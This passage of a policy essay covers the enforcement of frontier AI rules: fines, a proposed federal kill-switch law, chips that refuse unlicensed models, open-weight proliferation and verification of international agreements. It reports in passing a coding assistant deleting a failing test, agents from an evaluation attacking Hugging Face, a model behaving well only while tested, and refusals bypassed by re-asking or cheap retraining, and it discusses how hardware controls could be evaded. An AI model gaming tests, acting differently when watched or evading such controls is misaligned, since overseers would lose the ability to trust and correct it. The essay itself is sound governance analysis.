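This comparison makes the law look weaker than it is. It uses revenue rather than profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Deterrence depends on the gain from a particular breach, which may be small. A prosecutor may also be able to seek penalties for many violations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day, as an earlier federal draft would have done. A company caught breaking its promises could also lose customers, face private lawsuits and have to explain itself to investors. For a company about to go public, these consequences could cost much more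 than the fine. Still, it would take more than 700 maximum penalties to deter the breach in the example through fines alone.

Fines based on revenue look much stronger, but the European maximum depends on the previous year's revenue, and AI companies grow fast. Four quarters like Anthropic's latest would bring in $68 billion, making the maximum fine of 3% about $2 billion. A 10% chance of paying that costs $200 million on average, well above the $70 million gain. But Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $168 million, less than one day's revenue a year later, and a 10% chance of paying it would not deter the breach. The companies growing fastest, which may have the most to gain from an early release, therefore face the weakest fines relative to their current size.

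### Switching a system off

An unsafe system can keep running after its provider is penalised. In his 2023 testimony, Russell proposed a "termination obligation", which would require every provider to build in a demonstrably effective way to stop its system, along with any copies and any active software derived from it. The provider would have to use this mechanism under certain conditions, such as the system replicating itself. Demonstrating beforehand that the mechanism works reduces the risk that it fails in an emergency.

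California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have required a shutdown capability, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS finds no such duty in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would create one at the federal level. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, suspend particular users, cut off all users or shut the system down. An emergency order would work as follows:

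1. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the department determines that a serious incident has occurred.
2. It orders a response in proportion to the incident, from suspending certain accounts to a full shutdown.
3. The company preserves the weights and activity records, warns its users and confirms that it has obeyed.
4. Officials check this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.
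5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

The requirement to preserve the weights and records is sensible, because investigators will need them and a company in trouble has a reason to delete them. The bill also requires the department to consider moving essential services to a backup or an older version of the model, which could prevent a shutdown from causing an emergency at a hospital, for example.

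The bill's definitions are less satisfactory. A covered company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, a new model would be exempt in its first year, when people know least about it. The department could correct this, because it must update the definitions by rule. Incidents during "structured testing" do not count, and the bill covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties. These limits might have excluded the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

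Elsewhere the bill is very broad. It treats a system as out of control if, outside testing, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program could meet that definition, and officials would have to decide which of many such incidents were serious. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill is fairly clear about who would use it, but gives the department wide discretion over when.

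The bill would set penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company earning $60 million a day from a model could keep it online, pay the higher penalty and still profit. The department's main power would come from the courts, because it could ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction, and executives who defy a judge can be jailed. The bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the session.

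The effect of a withdrawal order depends on where the model runs. The developer of a hosted model can reject new requests, cancel customers' access keys and stop the programs that run the model. AI agents that depend on the model then stop, because they need a new answer from it before each step. Ordinary programs that an agent has installed on other computers may keep running, so investigators have to look for them.

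A downloaded model can run without a connection to its developer, so none of these steps affects it. Russell's termination obligation extends to copies, so a developer that publishes its weights could not meet it unless the chips contained an off-switch. Strictly applied, the obligation would ban open-weight models. The Kill Switch Act avoids this by covering only companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar, but it therefore does not cover downloaded copies.

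### Developers with little to lose

Enforcement works best on a company with revenue, assets and a reputation. If such a company's model fails its tests, the European Commission could demand that the company keep the model off the European market. In California, the company risks a penalty and a scandal if it releases the model in breach of its own framework, but may risk neither if the framework is vague.

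Much of European law applies only once a model is on the market, so if a company keeps a model internal, employees and embedded evaluators are the best sources of information for outsiders. A thief who has stolen a model's weights will not report incidents, so officials would have to find and seize the thief's computers.

The AI Act generally requires developers outside Europe to appoint a representative there whom officials can contact. A foreign company that sells nothing in Europe can ignore this requirement and any fine. The state laws do not cover small models. The Commission can designate a small model as a systemic risk, but only if it knows the model exists.

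## Chips that refuse to run unapproved software

Fines and shutdown orders work only on developers whom officials can find. A chip that checked every program before running it would enforce the rules wherever it was, even if it were stolen. Russell's type B machine depends on such a chip. Manufacturers already sell many of the necessary parts, but they designed them mainly to protect a chip's user from other people, and a regulator would need them to restrict the chip's owner.

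### Secure boot, attestation and expiring licences

Most modern phones already install only approved operating systems, as Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* points out, and can become useless to anyone who steals them. Their hardware enforces these limits with cryptography, so a thief can't remove them just by loading a different program.

The basic technique is secure boot. When the device starts, permanent code inside the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and can check the next program in the same way. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a companion feature called rollback protection, in which the chip rejects firmware whose version number is too low. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that lets people skip a check, and version 8 fixes it. Once a chip has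 moved to version 8, its owner can't go back to version 7, even though the manufacturer signed it.

Attestation lets someone check remotely what software a chip is running. As the chip starts, it records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it loads, and signs the record with a private key held in the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends this for AI chips that handle model weights, so that anyone sending sensitive data can first confirm that the chip is genuine and runs authorised firmware. Attestation doesn't by itself stop a program from running, but a developer can encrypt a model's weights and give the decryption key only to chips whose signed records show approved software.

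According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has both features, which use keys that Nvidia fuses into each chip during manufacture. But its protected mode does not cover jobs spread over several GPUs, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of them.

A licence adds a limit on use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it stops or slows down until the owner gets another licence. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later, so the idea has a commercial precedent.

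A remote "stop" command would be simpler, but the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block it, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out. Blocking a licence renewal only makes the chip stop sooner.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to run a model on a chip that needs a separate licence for each model. The procedure below combines two proposals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) ties each licence to one request from one chip, and *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) adds the model's identity, a budget and a period of validity.

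1. The company gives the licensing authority the model's weights and the program that runs them. The authority tests them, or checks a proof about them.
2. If satisfied, the authority computes a hash of the files.
3. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and the company passes it on to the authority.
4. The authority writes a licence containing the hash, the nonce, a budget of operations and an expiry date, and signs it with its private key.
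5. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the manufacturer built into the circuit. It also checks that the nonce is its own and that the licence has not expired.
6. The chip computes the hash of the files it is about to load and compares it with the hash in the licence.
7. If everything matches, the chip adds the budget to its allowance and runs the model, subtracting each operation as it goes. At zero it stops.

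If the company changes a single weight, the hash no longer matches and step 6 fails. If it copies the licence to a second chip, the nonce is wrong and step 5 fails. The check must cover the weights as well as the program, or an approved program could load an unapproved model. At 10 gigabytes a second, a chip could hash a terabyte of weights in 100 seconds, and would need to do so only when loading them.

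The budget determines how quickly the authority can stop a model. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so a budget of 10^20 lasts about three days. If the authority learns that the model is dangerous just after renewing the licence, it has to wait about three days for the budget to run out. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make honest users more vulnerable to a broken connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

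### Where the check would sit

Petrie's design spreads the check across the whole chip. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control something the chip needs, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. Every block would verify its own licences and keep its own allowance, which would start at zero whenever the chip powered on.

The blocks would take up little space on the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each, so Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this allowance is tight, because circuits that resist physical attack are larger. Even if each block were four times as big, the total would be only 2%.

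The nonces are also unlikely to repeat. If a million such chips renewed every block's licence twice a day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10^13 nonces. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^25.

Having so many blocks helps mainly because an attacker must defeat all of them without damaging the circuits they control. Suppose an attack on one block succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the chip is useless unless all 10,000 attacks succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of unlocking the chip is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But if the blocks share a design mistake, one trick might open them all. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip.

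Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put the check in a single, separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

Because the guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, it could apply more complicated rules than a countdown, such as a limit on the total computation that goes into a model trained on many chips. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to its chip's results, giving the number of operations used to produce them. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 operations, the combined receipt would show 9 × 10^24. Alternatively, it could show only that the total was below 10^25, which would reveal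 less about the developer's methods. The receipts have to track where each operation came from, because the same intermediate result may be used in several later ones, and a simple sum would count its operations more than once.

Authorities could change the rules through firmware updates, and a chip could stop working if its owner failed to install one, say, every three months. But the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept a 1–2% increase in cost in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leaders. For a $10 billion data centre, those increases would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion.

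The cheapest option is to use the performance counters that AI chips already have. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) shows how operators can estimate how many operations a GPU performs each second from two readings, its clock speed and how busy its matrix-multiplication circuits are. If the circuits can perform 10^15 operations a second at the current clock speed and are busy 40% of the time, the GPU is performing about 4 × 10^14. A regulator could set a maximum rate, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and someone who controls the firmware may be able to tamper with them. Ansari would use counters for cooperative companies under domestic regulation, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

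A chip could also slow a program down instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) simulated restrictions on a GPU's fast internal memory. Shrinking one part of this memory to an eighth of its size made the GPU process prompts up to 80% more slowly but barely affected how fast it generated answers. Lengthening the delay in reading from the same memory mainly slowed answer generation instead. If a model needs an hour to break into a network, running it at a fifth of its normal speed would give defenders four more hours to notice. Slowing the model helps little if a criminal needs only one short answer.

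### What a chip can verify and what it cannot judge

All of these designs check facts about a computation, such as whether a signature is valid, a file has a certain hash, a program has stayed within its budget or a formal proof is correct. None of these facts alone establishes that a model is safe, so the chip will run a dangerous model if the authority signed it by mistake.

A chip can enforce a limit on operations exactly, but the count measures the size of a computation and not its purpose.

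Some of the information needed to judge a model's use is not in the chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching a computer system for vulnerabilities, where the computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A chip could refuse to run the model without an approved misuse filter, which would stop users from removing the filter. But the filter would still have to infer the user's intentions, and the chip could guarantee only that the filter was running, not that its inferences were correct.

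The chip may also detect only part of the system. A developer could divide a large system into several networks that exchange small amounts of data, and run each one separately. The chip would then treat each network as a complete and fairly modest model. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting limits lower to allow for this, and requiring developers to report what their models are for.

Even so, a chip could make existing safety tests more useful. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* observes that outsiders often can't be confident that a test result came from the model it is attributed to, or that nobody has changed the model since. A hash and an attestation report can verify both. This would solve much of the problem of models that change after approval, since a chip would treat every changed version as a new model. It would not help with a model that recognises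 the test and behaves well until it is over, because the chip would only confirm that users are getting the model that was tested.

Proofs come closest to closing the gap, because a chip can check a proof instead of relying on an authority's judgment. It could check a long proof once, store the program's hash, and run the program from then on without rechecking the proof. But a chip could not enforce a general rule against causing harm without a mathematical specification of that rule, which nobody has written yet.

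Chandra and colleagues sum up the limitation by saying that attestation delivers "facts, not semantics". They would have the hardware enforce the budget and people judge whether there is harm, with a right to appeal. Their scheme uses a kind of market among the people affected by an AI agent to decide whether the agent may run. They consider a market unsuitable where harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, so in those cases a separately certified safety limit would take priority.

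### How far the technology has got

In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware into four levels of readiness. Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls, suspension of cloud accounts |
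| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, software location checks, attestation using commercial products |
| Needs research and development | On-chip operation counts, FlexHEG, embedded off-switches, hardware-enforced licences, attestation that can resist a state |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' signatures, limits built into chips on how they connect |

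The methods that work today mostly observe chips from outside or depend on a cloud company's cooperation. Almost everything that would make a chip refuse a program is in the third row, which Ansari reserves for plausible ideas without working prototypes. This may slightly understate FlexHEG's progress. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, the same month FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding. An early prototype is still far from a chip that can resist a hostile owner.

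Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If they started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years for FlexHEG hardware built into new chips, with 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. AI may speed up the design work, but factories still have to make the chips and customers have to buy them.

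Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data centre construction. That now looks out of reach for built-in hardware. Work published since Ansari's survey has mostly been designs and simulations. Ma and colleagues tested their memory restrictions on a software model of Nvidia's older A100, and wrote in July that enforcement mechanisms remained largely policy proposals. No American law is about to create demand for these mechanisms either. The toughest option in the Chip Security Act, as Newsroom America describes it, is for chips to signal their location.

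### Chips already in use

A manufacturer could add a licence check to some existing chips by changing their firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that this could take less than a year for chips with secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. The manufacturer might gain if governments then let it sell chips to customers it would otherwise be barred from supplying.

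The difficulty is getting owners to install the new firmware. A chip without it will keep running the old version, which works without a licence. Nvidia could make future software require the update, and most companies would probably comply to keep their support, but a smuggler content with the old software would have no reason to install it.

Petrie and Aarne also consider fitting a guarantee processor to existing machines, for example by replacing the card that connects a server to its network. Retrofitting is faster than waiting for new chips, but an owner can detach an added part more easily than one inside the chip. It works better for a company that wants to prove what it is doing than for one that wants to hide it.

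The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years for displacing old chips applies only to frontier development. A chip too slow for that can still run a finished model, so unlocked H100s could remain useful to a thief for many years after every frontier laboratory has replaced them.

### Owners with physical access

Locking chips away, as a bank does with its servers, may not protect them here because the attacker may own the building. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Companies trying to avoid the rules would mostly look for software mistakes, which well-implemented secure boot can largely prevent. Well-funded criminal groups could attack the hardware of selected chips, and states have laboratories that can examine and alter individual circuits. The H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack, because Nvidia designed them for cloud customers sharing a machine.

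Imperfect protection can still be useful. If unlocking a chip takes $20,000 of skilled work, unlocking 10,000 of them for a training run costs $200 million, and an operation that large is hard to keep secret. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips. But unlocking the 16 H100s needed to run a model with a trillion weights would cost only $320,000. Tamper resistance is therefore much better at preventing someone from training a new frontier model than from running a stolen one.

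A state might instead try to insert a secret weakness during design or manufacture, so that every chip has it from the start. Inspectors can look for this by taking apart a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips are compromised, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspectors would then have to recognise the alteration among billions of transistors.

### Who holds the signing key

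Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever holds the key that signs licences is in effect the governing authority, whatever the law says. A government with sole control could switch off a critic's data centre or a rival country's hospitals by letting their licences expire. Loss or theft of the key could be as harmful, since a loss would stop every chip that depended on it and a thief could license anything.

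Petrie's remedy is to keep backups in several places and require several independent parties to sign. Under a rule of three signatures out of five, for example, a thief would need three keys. Three members could still shut someone down by refusing to sign, though one or two could not. Approving an urgent licence would also take longer.

Petrie and colleagues would limit this power further with a baseline ruleset, a list of computations that a chip always permits, even without a licence. It might include computations on small clusters of chips and specific models that governments had already approved. The guarantee protects people only if it is hard to revoke, so the authorities could not reliably withdraw permission if an approved model turned out to be unsafe.

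Other countries may not accept the system if the United States controls the key. Ansari considers this a political problem that better engineering can't solve. The June shutdown of Fable 5 probably made the objection more persuasive. With remote locks in the chips, foreign customers could lose the use of hardware they had paid for as well as access to a model. Requiring several governments to sign each licence would reduce this risk, but nobody has designed such a scheme in detail, and each government would still have to trust that the chips contained no hidden switch.

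*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to monitor a data centre without a chip that both sides trust. Optical splitters would copy all the data on the cables in and out of the data centre, and a device would record hashes of it. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the original data, which a privacy-preserving facility would check for compliance. If the operator supplied altered data, its hash would not match the recorded one. A small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. The method is promising for verifying treaties, but auditors would discover a forbidden program only after it had run.

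### If the cryptography fails

Every signature in these designs depends on a mathematical problem that attackers can't solve in practice. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They did not name the weakened algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve signatures, the widely used older method in Petrie's main design.

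Petrie's security blocks can't switch to a new algorithm with a software update, as a website can, because the public key and the circuit that checks signatures are part of the silicon. Petrie made them permanent on purpose, since an attacker might also be able to replace any key that the authority could. If someone learned to forge signatures, the authority would have no good response. Ending licences would shut down honest owners' chips but not the forger's, and continuing to issue them would restrain only people who couldn't forge them.

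This is the strongest reason to follow Petrie's advice and mix several kinds of block on each chip. Some blocks could use the newer quantum-resistant signatures. Others could use a secret key that the chip shares with the authority. This method relies on different mathematics, but an attacker with physical access to the chip might extract the key. If forging one kind of signature opened only a quarter of the blocks, the rest would still stop the chip.

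Petrie also sketches a block that needs no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random and the authority must supply the bits stored there. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper has seen at most 5,000 of the bits, so on average they would know 25 of the next 50 and have a one in 2^25 (about 34 million) chance of guessing the rest. With a delay of one second per attempt, that many guesses would take about a year. This is weak by modern cryptographic standards, but it can't be weakened further by a mathematical discovery.

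### Who could still run an unapproved model

A law-abiding company would probably obey an order to withhold a model that failed its tests, so a chip that refused to run the model would add little. Such chips could be more useful for controlling models used inside a company, because they work the same way before and after release. But researchers may alter an experimental model many times a day, and waiting for a signature on each version would stop their work. A regulator would more likely license an amount of computation and let the company decide what to run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an evaluation that OpenAI had chosen to run, so a licence of this kind could have covered them.

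Hardware could do more against theft. If a developer keeps a model's weights encrypted whenever they are off the chip, and only approved chips can decrypt them, a thief who copies the file can't use it. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. It could also let a developer send a model to customers' own data centres without letting the customers alter it or remove its safeguards. The developer has to set this up before the theft, and it can't protect weights that are already public.

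The technology is most advanced for smaller models, where it is easiest to avoid. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that protected computing environments can already govern smaller and distilled models but not yet frontier ones. A hospital could use such an environment to prove that it runs an approved small model with its safeguards in place, but anyone who wants to run the same model without safeguards can use an ordinary computer, which doesn't check. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG would govern only the models that need the most computing power, and they expect governments to keep using conventional intelligence work to find terrorists who use smaller ones.

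## Published weights and foreign developers

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still led all other open-weight models a month later. If American officials had decided the next day that it was too dangerous to use, a licence, a fine or a shutdown order would have achieved very little, because Moonshot is outside their jurisdiction, other people already had the files, and ordinary computers don't check for a licence before running them. National rules on companies are similarly ineffective against stolen weights and small models that run on a gaming computer.

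### Why nobody can recall a published model

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Even if 100,000 people had downloaded a model and the developer persuaded 99.9% of them to delete it, 100 people would still have copies and could make more.

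Removing a model's safeguards can also be very cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers retrain. OpenAI could respond by checking customers' training examples or closing the service, but a developer that has published its weights can do neither. Attackers may not need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got round the refusal by asking again.

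Stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recalled. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. A state that steals a frontier model has strong reasons to conceal the theft, so defenders may not know that they need to prepare.

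### How a capability becomes cheaper

A developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing anything, by collecting the model's answers through its ordinary public service and training another model on them. This is called distillation. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. Training a published model with 30 billion weights on these 2 billion tokens takes about 6 × 30 billion × 2 billion = 3.6 × 10^20 operations, or about ten days' work for one H100. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is more than 250,000 times higher.

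The smaller model will not match the stronger one at everything, because it learns mainly what the examples cover. The stronger model's owner can look for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of systematic questions, though someone copying the model can spread the questions over many accounts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

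Training is getting cheaper even without distillation. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if the price of computing stayed the same, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million next year and less than $500,000 in three years.

Individual models fit this trend. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computation and scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if that figure is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 used much less computation. Its training computation is also below the European and Californian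 thresholds.

The price of using a model is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. In August 2025 Epoch found that a single gaming graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. A copy of the article on Longterm Wiki includes the caveat that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the true gap may be somewhat longer.

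### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

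Three months is probably an underestimate of the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't easily train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Raschka's index, the real gap is closer to six months. That would agree with Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which in October put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The leading open model there was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Closed developers also have unreleased models that no public comparison includes.

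Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have and which they lack. In AISI's tests, for example, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did as well on short tasks, each testing one hacking skill, as closed models released four months before it. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

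AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the open models were catching up at hacking. This may not last, as Ahmed reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips.

The gap matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. If the gap is six or seven months, open-weight models should have matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, by about November. But AISI warned in July that its measurements did not predict whether open developers would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

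### Three positions on open weights

Some people want developers to withhold the weights of any model with sufficiently dangerous abilities. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that open-weight models should not be exempt from safety rules, and that regulators should assume users will remove any safeguard they can. The main argument for caution is that a developer who delays publishing weights can still release them later, but cannot recall them once they are published.

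The weakness of this position is that a country can restrict only its own developers. If the United States had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo on 1 December, attackers would have lost almost nothing, because the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for nearly four weeks. An American ban would matter only for models better than the best Chinese ones. Restraint by one Chinese company would not be enough either. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong developers in China, compared with three at the American frontier.

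A second group would let developers release weights freely and regulate the hardware instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, argues that restrictions push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored copies, where nobody can oversee them. The paper also argues that restrictions hurt poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs, so a downloaded model is often the only advanced AI that a government elsewhere can run for itself. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, whose spread the United States tried and failed to stop in the 1990s.

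Gomes proposes three rules for new chips that can attest to what they are running, whether through FlexHEG or simpler features:

1. Any training run above a set amount of computation, well below the frontier, must produce a signed record of the computation used and the chips involved.
2. A model above a higher threshold, at roughly the current frontier, may run only as an identified instance on attested hardware, so that nobody can secretly multiply it.
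3. Each chip must regularly report that it complies. A chip that misses a report loses some of its capabilities but does not shut down.

These rules would usefully make large projects visible, but they don't address what Gomes considers the most serious danger, the easy removal of safeguards. Retraining on ten examples is far below any threshold that the first rule could sensibly use. The second rule seems to require encrypted weights that only approved chips can read, and a model with such weights is no longer open in the usual sense. Gomes accepts that older chips would escape the rules for years, and points out that the Montreal Protocol also allowed a long transition away from ozone-damaging gases. But unlike an old refrigerator, which contains a fixed amount of gas, an old chip can run every new model that fits in its memory.

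The third position is to accept that dangerous abilities will spread and to strengthen defences. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

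Epoch's work on the Firefox browser supports Papadatos's argument. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If prices keep falling at the rate in *The Price of Progress*, the same attack will cost $100 to $200 in a year. Browser makers can respond by shipping fixes faster, but nobody can immunise people against a pathogen that quickly.

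The best policy therefore depends on how quickly defenders can adapt. Withholding weights makes the most sense for models that would help someone build a biological weapon, since a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. For most hacking abilities, governments would do better to use the lag to repair software. A restriction on release will work only if the main countries with advanced developers adopt it.

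### What states would have to verify

Governments will be reluctant to restrict their own developers if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that every declared use of a large computing cluster was what the operator claimed and followed the rules. They also have to confirm that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

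Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s spent 30 days training a model with 6 × 10^24 operations. The chips could have performed about 10^25 operations at 40% of their top speed. The missing 4 × 10^24 might mean that the chips were idle, the software was inefficient, or the operator also trained a secret model.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each should be able to provide evidence on its own, so that the whole system does not fail if one layer does.

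| Layer | What inspectors would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Check the records that chips keep of their own work | A hostile supplier or owner may have compromised the chips |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate the total computation, and rerun parts of the declared job on a trusted computer | The operator may design the job to pass the rerun |
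| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a reason and a safe way to report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

In the example, power meters could show whether the chips had been idle. If they had been busy all month, the operator might still say that its software wasted much of that time. Inspectors would need to know how efficiently the declared job could have run, and Baker and colleagues list working this out as an unsolved research problem. Rerunning a random part of the job would show whether it gives the declared result, unless the operator had prepared code or data to fool the test.

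If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance of all six missing it would be 1 in 64. But the layers are not fully independent. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence will probably defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and may also make intelligence work harder. If those three layers always succeed or fail together, the chance of a miss rises to 1 in 16.

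The layers that depend on people could start with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on trusted computers, tamper-proof enclosures and ways to analyse the data. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that if the US government takes over development of the most advanced AI, it should set up a separate project to build such technology.

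Even a complete system would cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not detect someone running a published model on 16 chips. Inspectors could also confirm that everyone had followed the rules without knowing whether the rules made anyone safer, because that depends on the tests and limits in the treaty.

### Two plans for limiting computation

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" that would let governments temporarily stop all training runs above a computation threshold. They prefer a limit on computation to one based on dangerous abilities, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

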